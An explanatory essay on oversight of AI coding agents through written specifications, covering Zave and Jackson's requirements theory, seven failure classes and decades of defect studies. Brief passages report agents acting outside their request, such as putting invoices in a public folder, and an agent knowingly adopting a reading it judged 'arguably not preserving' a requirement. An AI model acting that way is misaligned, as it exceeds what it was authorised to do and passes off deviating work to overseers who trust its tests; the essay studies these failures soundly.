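# Where human specifications fail as oversight of AI-generated software

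## What does it mean to supervise AI coding through specifications, and where can it fail?

In spec-driven development, a written specification, rather than a chat, governs what an AI coding agent builds. A coding agent is software, built around a large language model, that plans, writes, runs and corrects code with little human intervention. A person says what they want, approves a document that describes it in detail, and later judges the finished program against that document, often without reading the code.

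The practice began as a response to "vibe coding", a term that Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A vibe coder describes a wish in a chat window, accepts the code that comes back and asks for changes until the program seems right. The standard complaint, as GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) puts it, is that someone who asks only for photo sharing in an app leaves perhaps thousands of details open. The model fills them in by guesswork, and the developer often learns which guesses were wrong only deep into the work. For the same request, *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) settles some of these details in writing. Photos must be JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 megabytes, they are reduced to 1,024 pixels on upload, and only the uploader can delete them. Such a document also outlives the chat, so colleagues and later agents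 can read it. The practice has spread fast. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports specification files in more than 73,000 public code repositories, almost all of them from 2025 or later.

Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, see an economic cause behind this. Agents make code cheap to produce, so human effort shifts to expressing requirements and evaluating the agents' output, while automation leaves engineers seeing less of the code itself. The specification then both instructs the agent and serves as the standard by which people oversee its work. Developers disagree about whether oversight through specifications can replace code review. The answer depends partly on which errors a specification can help people detect. Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding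 out and writing down what software is for, has spent about five decades studying how specifications fail.

### How the work runs

GitHub's toolkit Spec Kit divides the process into four phases. In the first, the person describes in general terms what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification. In the second, the person names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent breaks the plan into small tasks in the third phase and carries them out, one by one or in parallel, in the fourth. GitHub makes the person responsible for checking each document before the next phase begins, including looking for omissions and edge cases that the AI missed.

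The main tools for specification-driven coding are Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. They differ in how strictly they require a person's approval. Kiro asks for approval between phases, Spec Kit leaves it to the user to start each step, and OpenSpec requires no approval. In all three, the AI drafts the specification. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the tool generates the requirements document from the user's prompt, including acceptance criteria (the conditions under which the result counts as correct), edge cases and error handling.

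Agarwal and colleagues' interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built a tool for spec-driven development, support this. Nearly all of them had agents draft the specifications. They told the agents what they wanted and reviewed the drafts. A few wrote specifications themselves, mainly for the most uncertain work. Ten approved the specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on tests, automated gates and reviewer agents. Seven approved every phase, sometimes after only skimming the document, and three specified a whole system before any code existed. The participants were volunteers interested in the method, so the counts show that each way of working exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

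Nearly all of them verified the code through tests, and agents wrote most of those tests too. A test is one kind of conformance check, which is any check of the code against the specification. Other kinds include mathematical proofs and review by an AI or a human. Kiro can derive general properties from the written requirements and run the code on hundreds or thousands of random inputs to look for violations. The tools make conformance checks optional, though. Kiro's users choose whether to run such tests, and Spec Kit and OpenSpec verify a change on request.

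The agent writes the specification, the code and usually the tests, and the person steps in to say what they want and to approve the draft.

### Three forms

How long the specification continues to guide development varies. Writing for the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2025) compared three of the new tools in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* and sorted the practice into three levels, which Piskala later defined more fully.

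In specification-first development, people write the specification before the code and use it for the task at hand, then may discard it or let it go out of date. In specification-anchored development, they keep it for the life of the feature. Whoever changes the behaviour updates both the specification and the code, and tests that run on every change show when the two no longer match. In specification-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and machines regenerate the code from it. Car makers already do this when they generate control software from Simulink models that engineers have simulated, and the start-up Tessl wants to extend the method to software in general.

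Böckeler found that every approach called spec-driven development was at least specification-first, meaning that the specification is written before the code, but that the plan for maintaining the specification over time was often vague or missing. The different forms of spec-driven development are more alike as methods of oversight than they seem. Piskala points out that regenerating code from the specification prevents the two from drifting apart, which helps when the generator deserves trust. But a program that matches its specification perfectly is only as good as that specification, and regenerating the code doesn't bring the specification closer to what people need.

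### Requirement, specification, domain assumption

That last remark depends on a distinction that people blur in everyday talk about software. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked it out in the 1990s at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It is based on separating the machine, meaning the software and the computer it runs on, from the world around it.

A *requirement* is something that the people concerned need to be true in the world once the software runs, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A *specification* is the written statement of what the software must do. It relies on *domain assumptions*, which are beliefs about the world outside the software. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a teaching summary of Zave and Jackson's definitions, puts requirements and specifications in the optative mood, which expresses a wish, and domain assumptions in the indicative, since they describe the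 world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements are entirely about the world, which Zave later stressed by calling the environment "the only thing".

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo to show how the three fit together. One requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The software cannot enforce this directly, because it cannot make visitors insert coins or sense them walking in. It can only receive signals when a coin drops or somebody pushes the barrier, and send signals to lock or unlock the barrier.

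Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile to turn the requirement into something a programmer can build. Every entry follows a push, a locked barrier does not move, and hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derive a specification. In plain words, part of it requires that once pushes have used up all the coins, if the barrier is still unlocked, the system must lock it within 760 milliseconds.

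The general condition is

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. (Jackson and Zave's 1995 paper has E, for environment, in place of W.) The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left: if the assumptions are true and the software meets its specification, then the requirements hold.

The 760-millisecond figure shows how much can depend on W. If the damping wears out and visitors can follow one another at half-second intervals, software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets the specification, but some visitors get in free.

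*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives an example of a program that fails when it is moved to a new setting. The requirement is that only authorised people enter a building, and the specification is that the door unlocks when someone types a valid password. This works in an office where people keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same program still meets the specification but does not meet the requirement.

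### What a conformance check tests

For the requirements to hold in practice, the code must also do what the specification states. If C stands for the code running on its computer, this condition is C ⊢ S. Together with W, S ⊢ R, it guarantees that the requirements R are met whenever the assumptions W are true and the code is correct.

A conformance check tests whether the code satisfies the specification (C ⊢ S). It does not involve the assumptions about the world (W) or the requirements (R), so if the requirements change and nobody updates the specification, every test still returns the same result.

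Easterbrook breaks the question of whether a system serves its purpose into four:

- Does the program satisfy its specification?
- Does the specification satisfy the stated requirements, if the stated domain properties hold?
- Did we discover and understand all the relevant requirements?
- Did we discover and understand all the relevant domain properties?

He remarks that checking a program against its specification is entirely objective, given a precise enough specification and full knowledge of the program and the computer it runs on, and that a machine could conceivably do it. Coding agents have now largely taken over this check. Answering the other three questions requires someone who knows the world in which the software will run.

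In spec-driven development, a person's main chance to catch a mistake in the specification is at approval, when they compare the draft with an idea of the requirements that may not be written down anywhere. Lahiri states that the user is the only "oracle" (testers' term for whatever supplies the right answer) for whether a specification is correct. The documentation on property-based testing for the tool Kiro warns that a property that is too weak, or that states the wrong rule, will pass even though the software's behaviour is wrong.

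In practice, people discover some requirements only after work has begun, although this scheme treats R as fixed. Easterbrook grants that problem and solution cannot be fully separated, since a user who sees an early version usually thinks of new things to ask for. Several of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed worked out what they wanted while reading the agent's draft or watching the software take shape. The conformance check still misses requirements discovered this way, because the specification lacked them when the tests passed.

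### The seven failure classes

If C ⊢ S and W, S ⊢ R both hold, and the assumptions in W are true, the software does what people need. When it doesn't, at least one of these three conditions is false, and the possible failures fall into seven classes.

| Failure class | What has gone wrong | Does the code satisfy S? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | People need something that S does not state and that W and S do not guarantee | Yes |
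| Missing quality requirement | The same gap, where the missing part concerns how well or how safely the software works | Yes |
| Ambiguity | S allows two or more readings that lead to different software, and the code follows one that people did not mean | Yes, on that reading |
| Incorrect statement or false domain assumption | S states the wrong thing clearly, or relies on a belief about the world that is untrue | Yes |
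| Outdated statement | W, S ⊢ R held once; then the world or the needs changed and S did not | Usually |
| Unwanted addition | The code does something that S neither asks for nor forbids and that people would reject | Yes |
| Code that violates S | The code does not do what S states | No |

Some of these rows overlap logically, since a missing quality requirement is a kind of omission, and an unwanted addition is possible only because the specification omitted a prohibition. They are listed separately because the failures arise differently and call for different remedies. A customer may know that invoices are confidential and forget to write it down, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an agent might add.

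A conformance check is designed only to find code that violates S, the one failure that makes C ⊢ S false by definition. Checks also find other problems by accident. For example, a human reviewer who compares the code with the specification may notice that a confidentiality rule is missing, but they are then using their own knowledge of R and W, which the specification did not supply.

### One sentence, seven failures

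Suppose a company that sells in several countries approves a one-sentence specification, "A signed-in customer can download past invoices as PDF." The agent writes the feature and two tests, both of which pass. In the first test, a customer signs in, asks for an invoice from last year and receives a PDF. In the second, a visitor who has not signed in asks for the same invoice and is refused.

Nothing in the sentence limits customers to their own invoices. Suppose that the code finds an invoice by the number in the web address. A customer who alters one digit can then read what somebody else bought and paid. The company never stated the rule, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to state, and so this is an omission. The tests pass because the only condition in the specification is that the customer has signed in, and the nosy customer has. (One could equally file this rule under security,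 and so under quality requirements. Where the border runs matters little, since the check misses the gap on either side of it.)

The sentence also lacks a quality requirement for performance under load. On the first working day of the month, thousands of bookkeepers fetch their invoices at once, the server builds each PDF afresh, and downloads take minutes or break off. The agent's test missed this because it fetched one invoice on an idle machine. It could even be argued that the code meets the specification when a download takes four minutes, since the sentence sets no time limit.

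The word "past" is also ambiguous. It could mean every invoice issued before today, only those the customer has paid, or only those from accounting years that the company has closed. If the agent chooses paid invoices, a customer who wants to pay last week's bill will not find it. The same agent wrote the test based on the same reading, so the test passes when unpaid invoices are left out of the list. The person who approved the sentence had one meaning in mind and may never learn that the agent had to choose between several.

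The lookup by number relies on an unstated domain assumption that each number belongs to only one invoice. In this company, the French and German branches both number their invoices from 1, so a customer who buys from both asks for French invoice 1047 and gets the German one. The test data came from a single country, where the assumption is true. If the specification had said "every invoice has a unique number", the software would still have failed, but a careful reader could have caught the error.

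A year later the company adopts a new retention rule and must erase invoices after a set number of years, but nobody revises the specification. The code keeps serving invoices that should have been erased, and the tests still pass because the specification, code and tests all agree. A check can also flag correct code, which is why the table has "usually" in this row. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification under which a session expires after 30 minutes. If someone later changes the limit in the code to 60 minutes on purpose without updating the specification, the check raises an alarm even though the code is right. It would raise the same alarm if the agent had written 60 by mistake, so a person has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

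Now suppose that the agent, to make downloads faster, stores finished PDFs in a public folder. Nobody asked for this, but nothing forbade it. The download tests still pass, but anyone who guesses a file's address can read the invoice without signing in. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study by Qu and colleagues that measured how often a coding agent acts outside the request in this way. The study ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code, with the model GLM-4.6, on 76 paired scenarios. The agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but in 0.0% when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope.

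Finding such an act requires a different check from one for conformance. Abdo and Brom's own workflow takes an inventory of the project's files before the agent starts and compares it with a new one after each block of tasks, looking for changes that no task declared. This would reveal an unexpected folder of invoices if the folder is in the directory the inventory covers, but not an unwanted function in a file the agent had permission to edit.

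Finally, the code may return a web page when the specification asks for a PDF. The test that checks the file type fails, the agent repairs the code, and the test passes, possibly before any person learns of the error. In this case, supervision by specification works as its advocates describe.

Even this class requires that the test follow the specification as written. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) apply Zave and Jackson's argument to agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then commit to one that does not. In their main example, an agent had to extend a Python library so that new data would repair failed fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct, but then switched to merging everything, which could overwrite good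 data. It noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

Those tests came from a benchmark, and the agent had no part in writing them. Having the agent review its own work helped much less. On the benchmark's 113 tasks, the pass rate was 44.2% when the agent was asked to review its plan for mistakes and 43.4% with no review. In the same comparison, Wang and Zhang raised the rate to 49.6% by asking the agent to advise the task writers on where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and then having it check each of those places against the text.

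In ordinary spec-driven work, the agent that judged its reading "likely acceptable" may also write the tests, and it can apply the same reading there. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Some of their interviewees therefore insisted that an agent must never review its own implementation.

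## How often do specifications leave requirements out, and why?

Conformance checks are not designed to find requirements missing from a specification, so how much these omissions weaken oversight depends on how often they occur. Researchers have tried to measure their frequency since the 1970s, mostly by collecting reported specification defects and sorting them by type.

### Counting the defects

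In *Software Requirements* (1976), Bell and Thayer compared the problems found in two specifications, one from a classroom exercise and one for a missile defence system. One team of graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, expanded a one-paragraph request for a job-matching system into a 48-page specification, and a second team recorded the problems they met while designing a system from it. The missile defence software had a million machine instructions and a 2,500-page specification, in which reviewers reported 972 separate problems in 1973 and 1975. Requirements that were "missing/incomplete/inadequate" made up about 24% of the problems in the first missile review, 21% in the second and 22% in the students' specification. Incorrect requirements made up more than 30% each time. Bell and Thayer had not expected such different projects to have such similar results.

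Basili and Weiss (1981), in *Evaluation of a Software Requirements Document by Analysis of Change Data*, studied the requirements specification for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Davis, Overmyer and colleagues, in *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification* (1993), cite a count of 88 errors in the 400-page document, which they say was written by experts in requirements. They don't break the errors down by type, so the figure shows only that expert authors make many mistakes. The acknowledgements in the second published release of the specification, *Software Requirements of the A-7E Aircraft*, thank a colleague for uncovering factual errors and ambiguities, and other team members for refining the text over ten years or more.

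A much fuller record comes from the car supplier Bosch. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analysed the development of a voltage converter for a hybrid vehicle, which involved about 50 people and some 2,000 system requirements. In four and a half years the engineers reported 588 defects in those requirements, 509 during requirements reviews and 79 later, in design, testing or other work. The researchers sorted the defects by the qualities that the IEEE 830 standard requires of a specification. They classed 205 as incorrect (35%), 154 as incomplete (26%) and only 48 as ambiguous (8%).

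*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) describes work with Brazil's national development bank on software that records the guarantees behind its loans. An outside firm's employees wrote the requirements as use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses the system, and bank staff inspected them. In the last and largest of three rounds, the inspectors found 214 defects in 35 use cases, including 76 omissions and 46 incorrect facts. Eleven omissions concerned business rules. In ten more, a use case lacked a link to the rule that governs it, and in another ten it did not name a person or system that takes part. The writers also left out ten details of the screen prototype and seven form fields, and five times they did not identify which fields were mandatory.

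*Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (Frattini, 2024) examines issues at the telecoms company Ericsson, whose experts record the phase of work in which each issue's cause arose. Frattini took 100 issues from 2021 to 2023 that the experts had traced to requirements work and excluded those that turned out to have other causes. Missing requirements accounted for 53 of the 79 cases in the final count, inconsistency for 11, ambiguity for 8 and incorrect requirements for only 4.

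| Study | Source of the reports | Label for missing content | Share | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and Thayer, missile defence | Two requirements reviews | Missing, incomplete or inadequate | About 24% and 21% | Over 30% |
| Bell and Thayer, student project | Designers using the document | The same | About 22% | Over 30% |
| Langenfeld and colleagues | Reviews and later work | Incomplete | 26% | 35% |
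| Kalinowski and colleagues | One round of inspections | Omission | 36% | 21% |
| Frattini | Issues traced to requirements | Completeness | 67% | 5% |

These figures are shares of the defects, so a careful author with few defects could still have a high share of omissions. Relative to document size, the missile reviewers reported roughly one gap for every 35 to 40 paragraphs, Bosch's engineers about one for every 13 requirements over the life of the project, and the bank's inspectors more than two per use case. These rates can't be used to rank the projects, because a use case is far longer than a single requirement. But they suggest that anyone who approves a specification of more than a few pages should expect it to leave something out.

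### What the labels cover

The share of missing content in the table ranges from about a fifth to two thirds, but the four labels mean different things. Bell and Thayer's class includes requirements that are present but inadequate, and paragraphs that still read "to be determined". At Bosch, "incomplete" often means that a stated requirement is missing a part. The engineers wrote requirements with named parameters and kept the values in a database, and in 18 cases nobody had entered the value. In another 34, the requirement applied only to some versions of the converter, such as those with a cooling fan, but the author had forgotten to say so. These 52 cases make up a third of the incomplete class. A missing link at the Brazilian bank is also less serious than a missing rule, because the rule may well appear elsewhere in the documentation.

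Studies sometimes record gaps under other categories. Bosch's engineers sometimes entered a plausible value to run a test before the hardware data arrived, then forgot to replace it. Langenfeld and colleagues count seven such cases as incorrect, although each began as a missing value that an engineer guessed. Bell and Thayer left "incomplete" off the students' form because they feared that the team would report every place where the specification could have included more detail. The students had to use "more information needed" or "other" instead.

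People also disagree about how to classify a requirements problem. The students had ticked "ambiguous" where Bell and Thayer saw two requirements in conflict. At Bosch, a check of 16 reports found 75% agreement on the class. Basili and Weiss (1983), in *A Methodology For Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data*, warn that results of this kind are quite sensitive to the classification scheme. In their own work on software changes, up to half of the data could be wrong unless someone interviewed the people who had supplied it. With errors that large, the difference between 21% and 26% means little.

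Ericsson's 67% may reflect what its database records. The database includes issues from external customers, who know what they need whatever the specification states, and leaves out errors corrected on paper before they caused trouble. Late discovery alone doesn't seem to explain the figure, because incompleteness accounted for 27% of the defects Bosch found in reviews and 24% of those it found later. Langenfeld and colleagues cite a similarly high figure from Lauesen and Vinter's study of a system for locating sources of noise, where about 60% of the requirements defects were unstated demands.

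### The omissions nobody reported

All these counts include only defects that somebody noticed and wrote down. The student project shows how many can go unrecorded. The design team handed in 20 forms describing a total of 32 problems. Barry Boehm, who taught the class and sat in on the meetings between the two teams, estimated that there were more than 50, and his notes on the specification recorded several times as many again, though some of those may be duplicates. Senior staff at Bell and Thayer's company, TRW, had judged the specification better than most.

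In industry, missing requirements may go unreported for other reasons too. Bell and Thayer remark that filling in a problem report takes little effort, but that putting a criticism in writing and then defending it is psychologically hard, so people report only what seems serious. Loosely run projects keep no such records, so they are absent from the statistics. A missing requirement may also be recorded later as a programming error. In four large projects that Bell and Thayer cite, "missing logic" was the most common type of software error in testing, at 8% to 18% of all problems. They believed that incomplete requirements caused much of it but could no longer trace individual errors to their sources.

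This would matter less if people overlooked every type of defect equally often. If Bosch's engineers noticed 80% of the incorrect requirements but only 40% of the incomplete ones, their 205 and 154 reports would correspond to about 256 incorrect requirements and 385 incomplete ones, making incomplete requirements the more common defect. Nobody has measured the real rates for that project. Readers plausibly do overlook omissions more often, though, because they can compare a wrong statement with what they know, but have nothing to compare when a statement is missing.

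Frattini's interviews at Ericsson point the same way. Eight engineers who worked from requirements every day went through eleven themes with Frattini, completeness among them. In the statements that Frattini could use, only four faults came up more than once: requirements that dictate a solution, that bundle several demands together, that are wordy, and that are too dense. All of these are visible on the page. Missing requirements, which dominated the issue reports from the same company, were not on that list. (Frattini had to discard 44 of the 84 interview statements as too vague, and some of those may have concerned gaps.)

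Davis and colleagues explain why no better count is available. They borrow a scheme by Alexander that sorts everything users will ever need into four groups. Group A holds the requirements that people know and have thought of, which are the ones that typically reach the specification. People also know those in group B but have not thought about them or put them into words. In group C are needs that people recognise without understanding them well enough to describe them, and in group D are needs of which nobody is aware. The completeness of a specification would then be

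n<sub>A</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub> + n<sub>C</sub> + n<sub>D</sub>),

where each n is the number of requirements in that group. Davis and colleagues concede that they do not know how to measure C or D. They suggest dividing by A and B alone, which gives a number one can at least estimate, but that number can reach 100% while whole areas of need are missing.

### How requirements get lost

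Group B contains tacit knowledge, such as the invoice company's unstated rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Interviews and brainstorming can bring out this knowledge, according to Davis and colleagues, but someone has to be there to ask. Even then, it may be scattered. The team that documented the A-7 software had a working program and experienced maintenance staff to consult, but found that no single person could answer all its questions, that different people answered some of them differently, and that a few could be settled only by experimenting with the existing system.

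*A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* (Walia and Carver, 2009) draws a wider list of causes from 149 papers in software engineering and psychology. It separates the error, a human misunderstanding or slip, from the fault it produces in the document. Many of the errors listed are failures to reach the right people. Project teams let a few selected users define everything, sometimes because of rivalry among the developers, or do not realise that other sources of requirements exist. In one example, several sub-teams write a specification together and leave out a function because each assumes that another will include it, though every sub-team's own part may look complete.

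Specifications also omit exceptional cases. One cause that Walia and Carver list is the inability to consider every case that an exact description of the system's behaviour would have to cover. Specification writers describe the normal course of events, but the number of departures from it grows quickly. In Bell and Thayer's example from missile defence, a specification states how fast the software must respond to a normal signal, and the design meets this requirement. But unusual signals may arrive quite often, and an unlucky sequence of them can delay the response until the system is useless against an attack. Bell and Thayer argue that the designers of a single module can hardly be expected to foresee this unless the requirements mention such sequences.

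Practitioners mostly blame people for missing requirements. Kalinowski and colleagues analysed answers from 74 Brazilian organisations to NaPiRE, an international family of surveys on trouble with requirements. Of these organisations, 31 (42%) listed incomplete or hidden requirements among their critical problems, and 12 ranked them first, more than for any other problem. The researchers used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how probable each cause is once a problem has occurred. For incomplete or hidden requirements, it gave a 70% probability to causes in the category "people". Within that category, poorly qualified requirements staff (59%) and missing domain knowledge (20%) accounted for most of the probability. Lack of customer engagement also scored high. These are opinions about causes, and the estimates for this problem rest on about 31 answers.

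At the bank, the writers and inspectors discussed particular omissions together, so their explanations are more concrete. They attributed missing details of business rules to the complexity of the domain, writers' insufficient knowledge of it, and the lack of any check for completeness. They blamed missing links to rules on the huge number of rules, many of which other people had written for an earlier module.

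A coding agent that drafts a specification from a short prompt is in a similar position to the bank's outside writers. It may know how to write a good use case, and know far more about software than they did, but it has to learn the bank's rules from documents or from what somebody thinks to mention. Better drafting would remove many of the gaps that come from inexperience or forgetfulness. It would help less with a rule that no document contains and that the person writing the prompt takes for granted, or has never heard of because it belongs to another department.

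### What human builders do with a gap

Programmers have long worked from incomplete specifications. Bell and Thayer describe ordinary projects of the 1970s in which programmers settled open questions about the requirements as they saw fit and told their colleagues informally. Davis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that developers are likely to fill gaps in a specification with assumptions about the intended behaviour, and that these assumptions may be false.

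Ericsson's issue reports fit this. Of the 53 cases with a missing requirement, 34 led to an incorrect implementation and 13 to an incomplete one. The reports do not record the developers' reasoning, but more incorrect implementations would be expected if developers filled gaps with guesses instead of leaving them open. An absent feature is also easier for a customer to notice than one that follows the wrong rule.

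Human engineers have some protection against this. In interviews at Ericsson, engineers told Frattini that a poorly written requirement did less damage when the person working from it had helped write it, had experience, or could talk to colleagues about it. Such people didn't rely on the document alone to know what to build.

Bell and Thayer observed that developers often recognised a deficient requirement only when they tried to design something that would meet it. The team that reported the 32 problems in the student project was designing a system and had not been asked for a full review. How much such a team finds depends on how far the work goes. The students' specification contained open-ended phrases such as "including but not limited to" and lists that ended in "etc.", which leave a customer free to demand further functions after the system is finished. The design team did not report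 these, and Bell and Thayer suspected this was because it never reached a detailed design, where it would have had to decide what "etc." meant.

Under spec-driven development, the agent does the detailed design and coding, so it has to decide what "etc." in a specification covers. If it decides without telling anyone, the project loses an unplanned check that earlier projects had. Omissions found late also take many hours to fix. At Bosch, the 19 incomplete requirements found outside the regular reviews took an average of 17 working hours each to repair, compared with 12 for incorrect ones. Faster coding will reduce that figure, but part of the work was reviewing and testing, and someone still has to notice the problem.

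### Finding what is missing

Software can find missing information when it is clear where that information should be. Langenfeld and colleagues note that a tool could automatically detect defects such as Bosch's parameters without values. Searching a document for "to be determined" or "etc." is just as easy. A coding agent can do this in seconds, and there is little reason to approve a specification that has not passed such a search.

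Davis and colleagues describe a more ambitious method for software whose behaviour depends on its current state. The author lists every state the system can be in and every input it can receive, then checks that the specification gives a response for each combination. With n<sub>s</sub> states, n<sub>i</sub> inputs and n<sub>u</sub> distinct combinations that the specification covers, completeness is

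n<sub>u</sub> / (n<sub>i</sub> × n<sub>s</sub>).

The one-sentence specification for downloading invoices involves two states, signed in and not signed in, and one input, a request for an invoice. It covers one of the two combinations, so it scores one half. If the author adds that visitors who have not signed in are refused, the score rises to 1, but a customer can still read other people's invoices. The method reveals this gap only if somebody thinks to list requests for one's own invoice and for someone else's as separate inputs. That makes four combinations, and the author has to decide what happens in each. Davis and colleagues recommend the measure only for well-understood, bounded problems, because for other problems the lists of states and inputs are likely to be incomplete. The measure does not cover quality requirements.

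Inspectors can also use known omissions to find others. Walia and Carver describe a technique called error abstraction, in which inspectors examine a group of related faults, work out the misunderstanding behind them and then search for other faults it may have caused. For example, if two requirements lack the same piece of information, whoever wrote them probably did not understand that part of the system, so everything else written about it should be rechecked. The technique's weakness is that it depends heavily on the inspectors' skill at guessing what the writer misunderstood.

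The Brazilian bank tried something similar on a larger scale. During the second round of work, it introduced a checklist organised by type of defect and held meetings to validate the inspections. Over the three rounds, defects fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per function point, a measure of software size. Between the second round and the third, which was about 40% larger, missing links to business rules dropped from 21 to 10, while missing details of the rules rose from 7 to 11. Relative to size, missing links fell by two thirds and missing details stayed about the same. These numbers are small, and the team was learning as it went. Still, the difference makes sense, because writers can learn to add links if reminded often enough, but the details of a rule have to come from someone who knows it.

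Davis and colleagues suggest prototypes for finding needs that people cannot yet describe or do not know they have, because seeing one feature sometimes makes people aware of another. Coding agents make prototypes much faster to build than they were in 1993. A person can have a rough version of the software within the hour and show it to its future users before approving any specification. Showing it to them still takes effort, but if only the developer tries the prototype, it will reveal only what the developer already half knows. Davis and colleagues add that some gaps in people's knowledge of their own requirements may not come to light until after the system is in use.

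## How much harm does ambiguous wording do?

A requirement can be in the specification and still lead to the wrong software if its wording allows two readings. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Both programs satisfy the request as worded. A language model will typically keep one copy of each number, so a user who expected [1,3,4] gets code that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

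Ambiguity made up only about 8% of the cases in the Bosch defect counts and about 10% in the Ericsson counts, far less than missing content. Those counts come from human engineers, who could talk to one another. Coding agents read the same kind of text under different conditions, so this evidence has to be compared with experiments on generated code.

### Kinds of ambiguity

*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) summarises a widely used classification by Berry and colleagues, which sorts ambiguities by where the doubt comes from. The examples for three of the kinds come from two studies of generated code, *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

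| Kind | Source of the doubt | Example | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | Keep the strings that contain the given "pattern" | The exact characters, or a search pattern in which some characters have special meanings |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several structures | "Output the square of A + B" | (A + B)², or A² + B |
| Semantic | The sentence has more than one logical meaning | Remove duplicates | Keep one copy, or keep none |
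| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on the context | Show prices in the local currency | The customer's currency, or the branch's |

Many authors also count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, as in "within a reasonable time", where the wording sets no clear limit. These kinds are hard to separate cleanly, and vagueness in particular overlaps with omission.

For software, only some of these doubts matter. Yang and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, I and I′, and there is at least one input x for which

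F<sub>I</sub>(x) ≠ F<sub>I′</sub>(x),

where F<sub>I</sub>(x) is the output that reading I calls for. The two readings of "remove duplicates" give the same result for [1,2,3] and different results for [1,2,3,2,4]. A test that uses only lists without repeated numbers would therefore pass under either reading.

### Readers who disagree without noticing

Most ambiguous sentences do no harm, because everyone reads them the same way. Chantree and colleagues called this *innocuous* ambiguity in 2006, and used *nocuous* for ambiguity that readers interpret differently.

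de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, show how far apart the two can be. They ran 102 requirements from a Dutch project through a program that lists the possible grammatical structures of a sentence, and it found an average of 33 per requirement. Three experienced professionals then wrote down what they took each requirement to mean. They agreed on 36 of them, found two readings for 41 and three for the remaining 25.

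Readers can also agree on what a requirement means and overlook a remaining ambiguity. One requirement was for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages". Grammatically, the percentages could belong to the new values alone, but all three professionals took them to express the difference between old and new. A programmer still has to choose whether to divide that difference by the old value or the new one. If a price rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25% of the old value and 20% of the new.

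A reader who sees only one meaning in an ambiguous requirement has no reason to ask whether it is the right one, and Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Tjong, Hartley and Berry call the cause "subconscious disambiguation", in which readers settle on a meaning so quickly that the text never seems unclear to them. Ambiguity is therefore hard to find by asking people to mark unclear sentences. Someone who approves "remove duplicates" expecting [1,3,4] will find the sentence clear, and so may a colleague who expects [1,2,3,4].

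### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

De Bruijn and Dekkers examined the requirements from a failed project. A contractor spent more than 40,000 hours on a data-processing system that it had expected to build in 10,000. The customer cancelled the project in May 2009, after an independent test team reported over 100 blocking problems. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of these problems.

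The researchers analysed 40 of the 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned the requirements. They already suspected that five of the 40 stemmed from ambiguity, and they picked the other 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if the software met the requirement on one valid reading, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. One issue met all three conditions. Its requirement said that batch jobs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found them too slow. Speeding them up took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the budget overrun.

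Omissions seem to have done more damage than ambiguous wording. For five of the 40 issues, de Bruijn and Dekkers found no requirement at all. They attributed another 27 to incorrect implementation because the contractor had accepted the complaints, but when they examined 13 of these more closely, they found no requirement for nine. The contractor had simply agreed that the testers' wishes were reasonable.

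This was one project, and the method would miss some misreadings. The testers worked from the requirements document, so if they and the contractor shared a reading that the customer did not, nobody would have filed an issue. Still, the result is striking, because professionals disagreed about nearly two thirds of the sampled requirements. *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2013 study by Philippo and colleagues that also found ambiguity had a negligible effect on later work.

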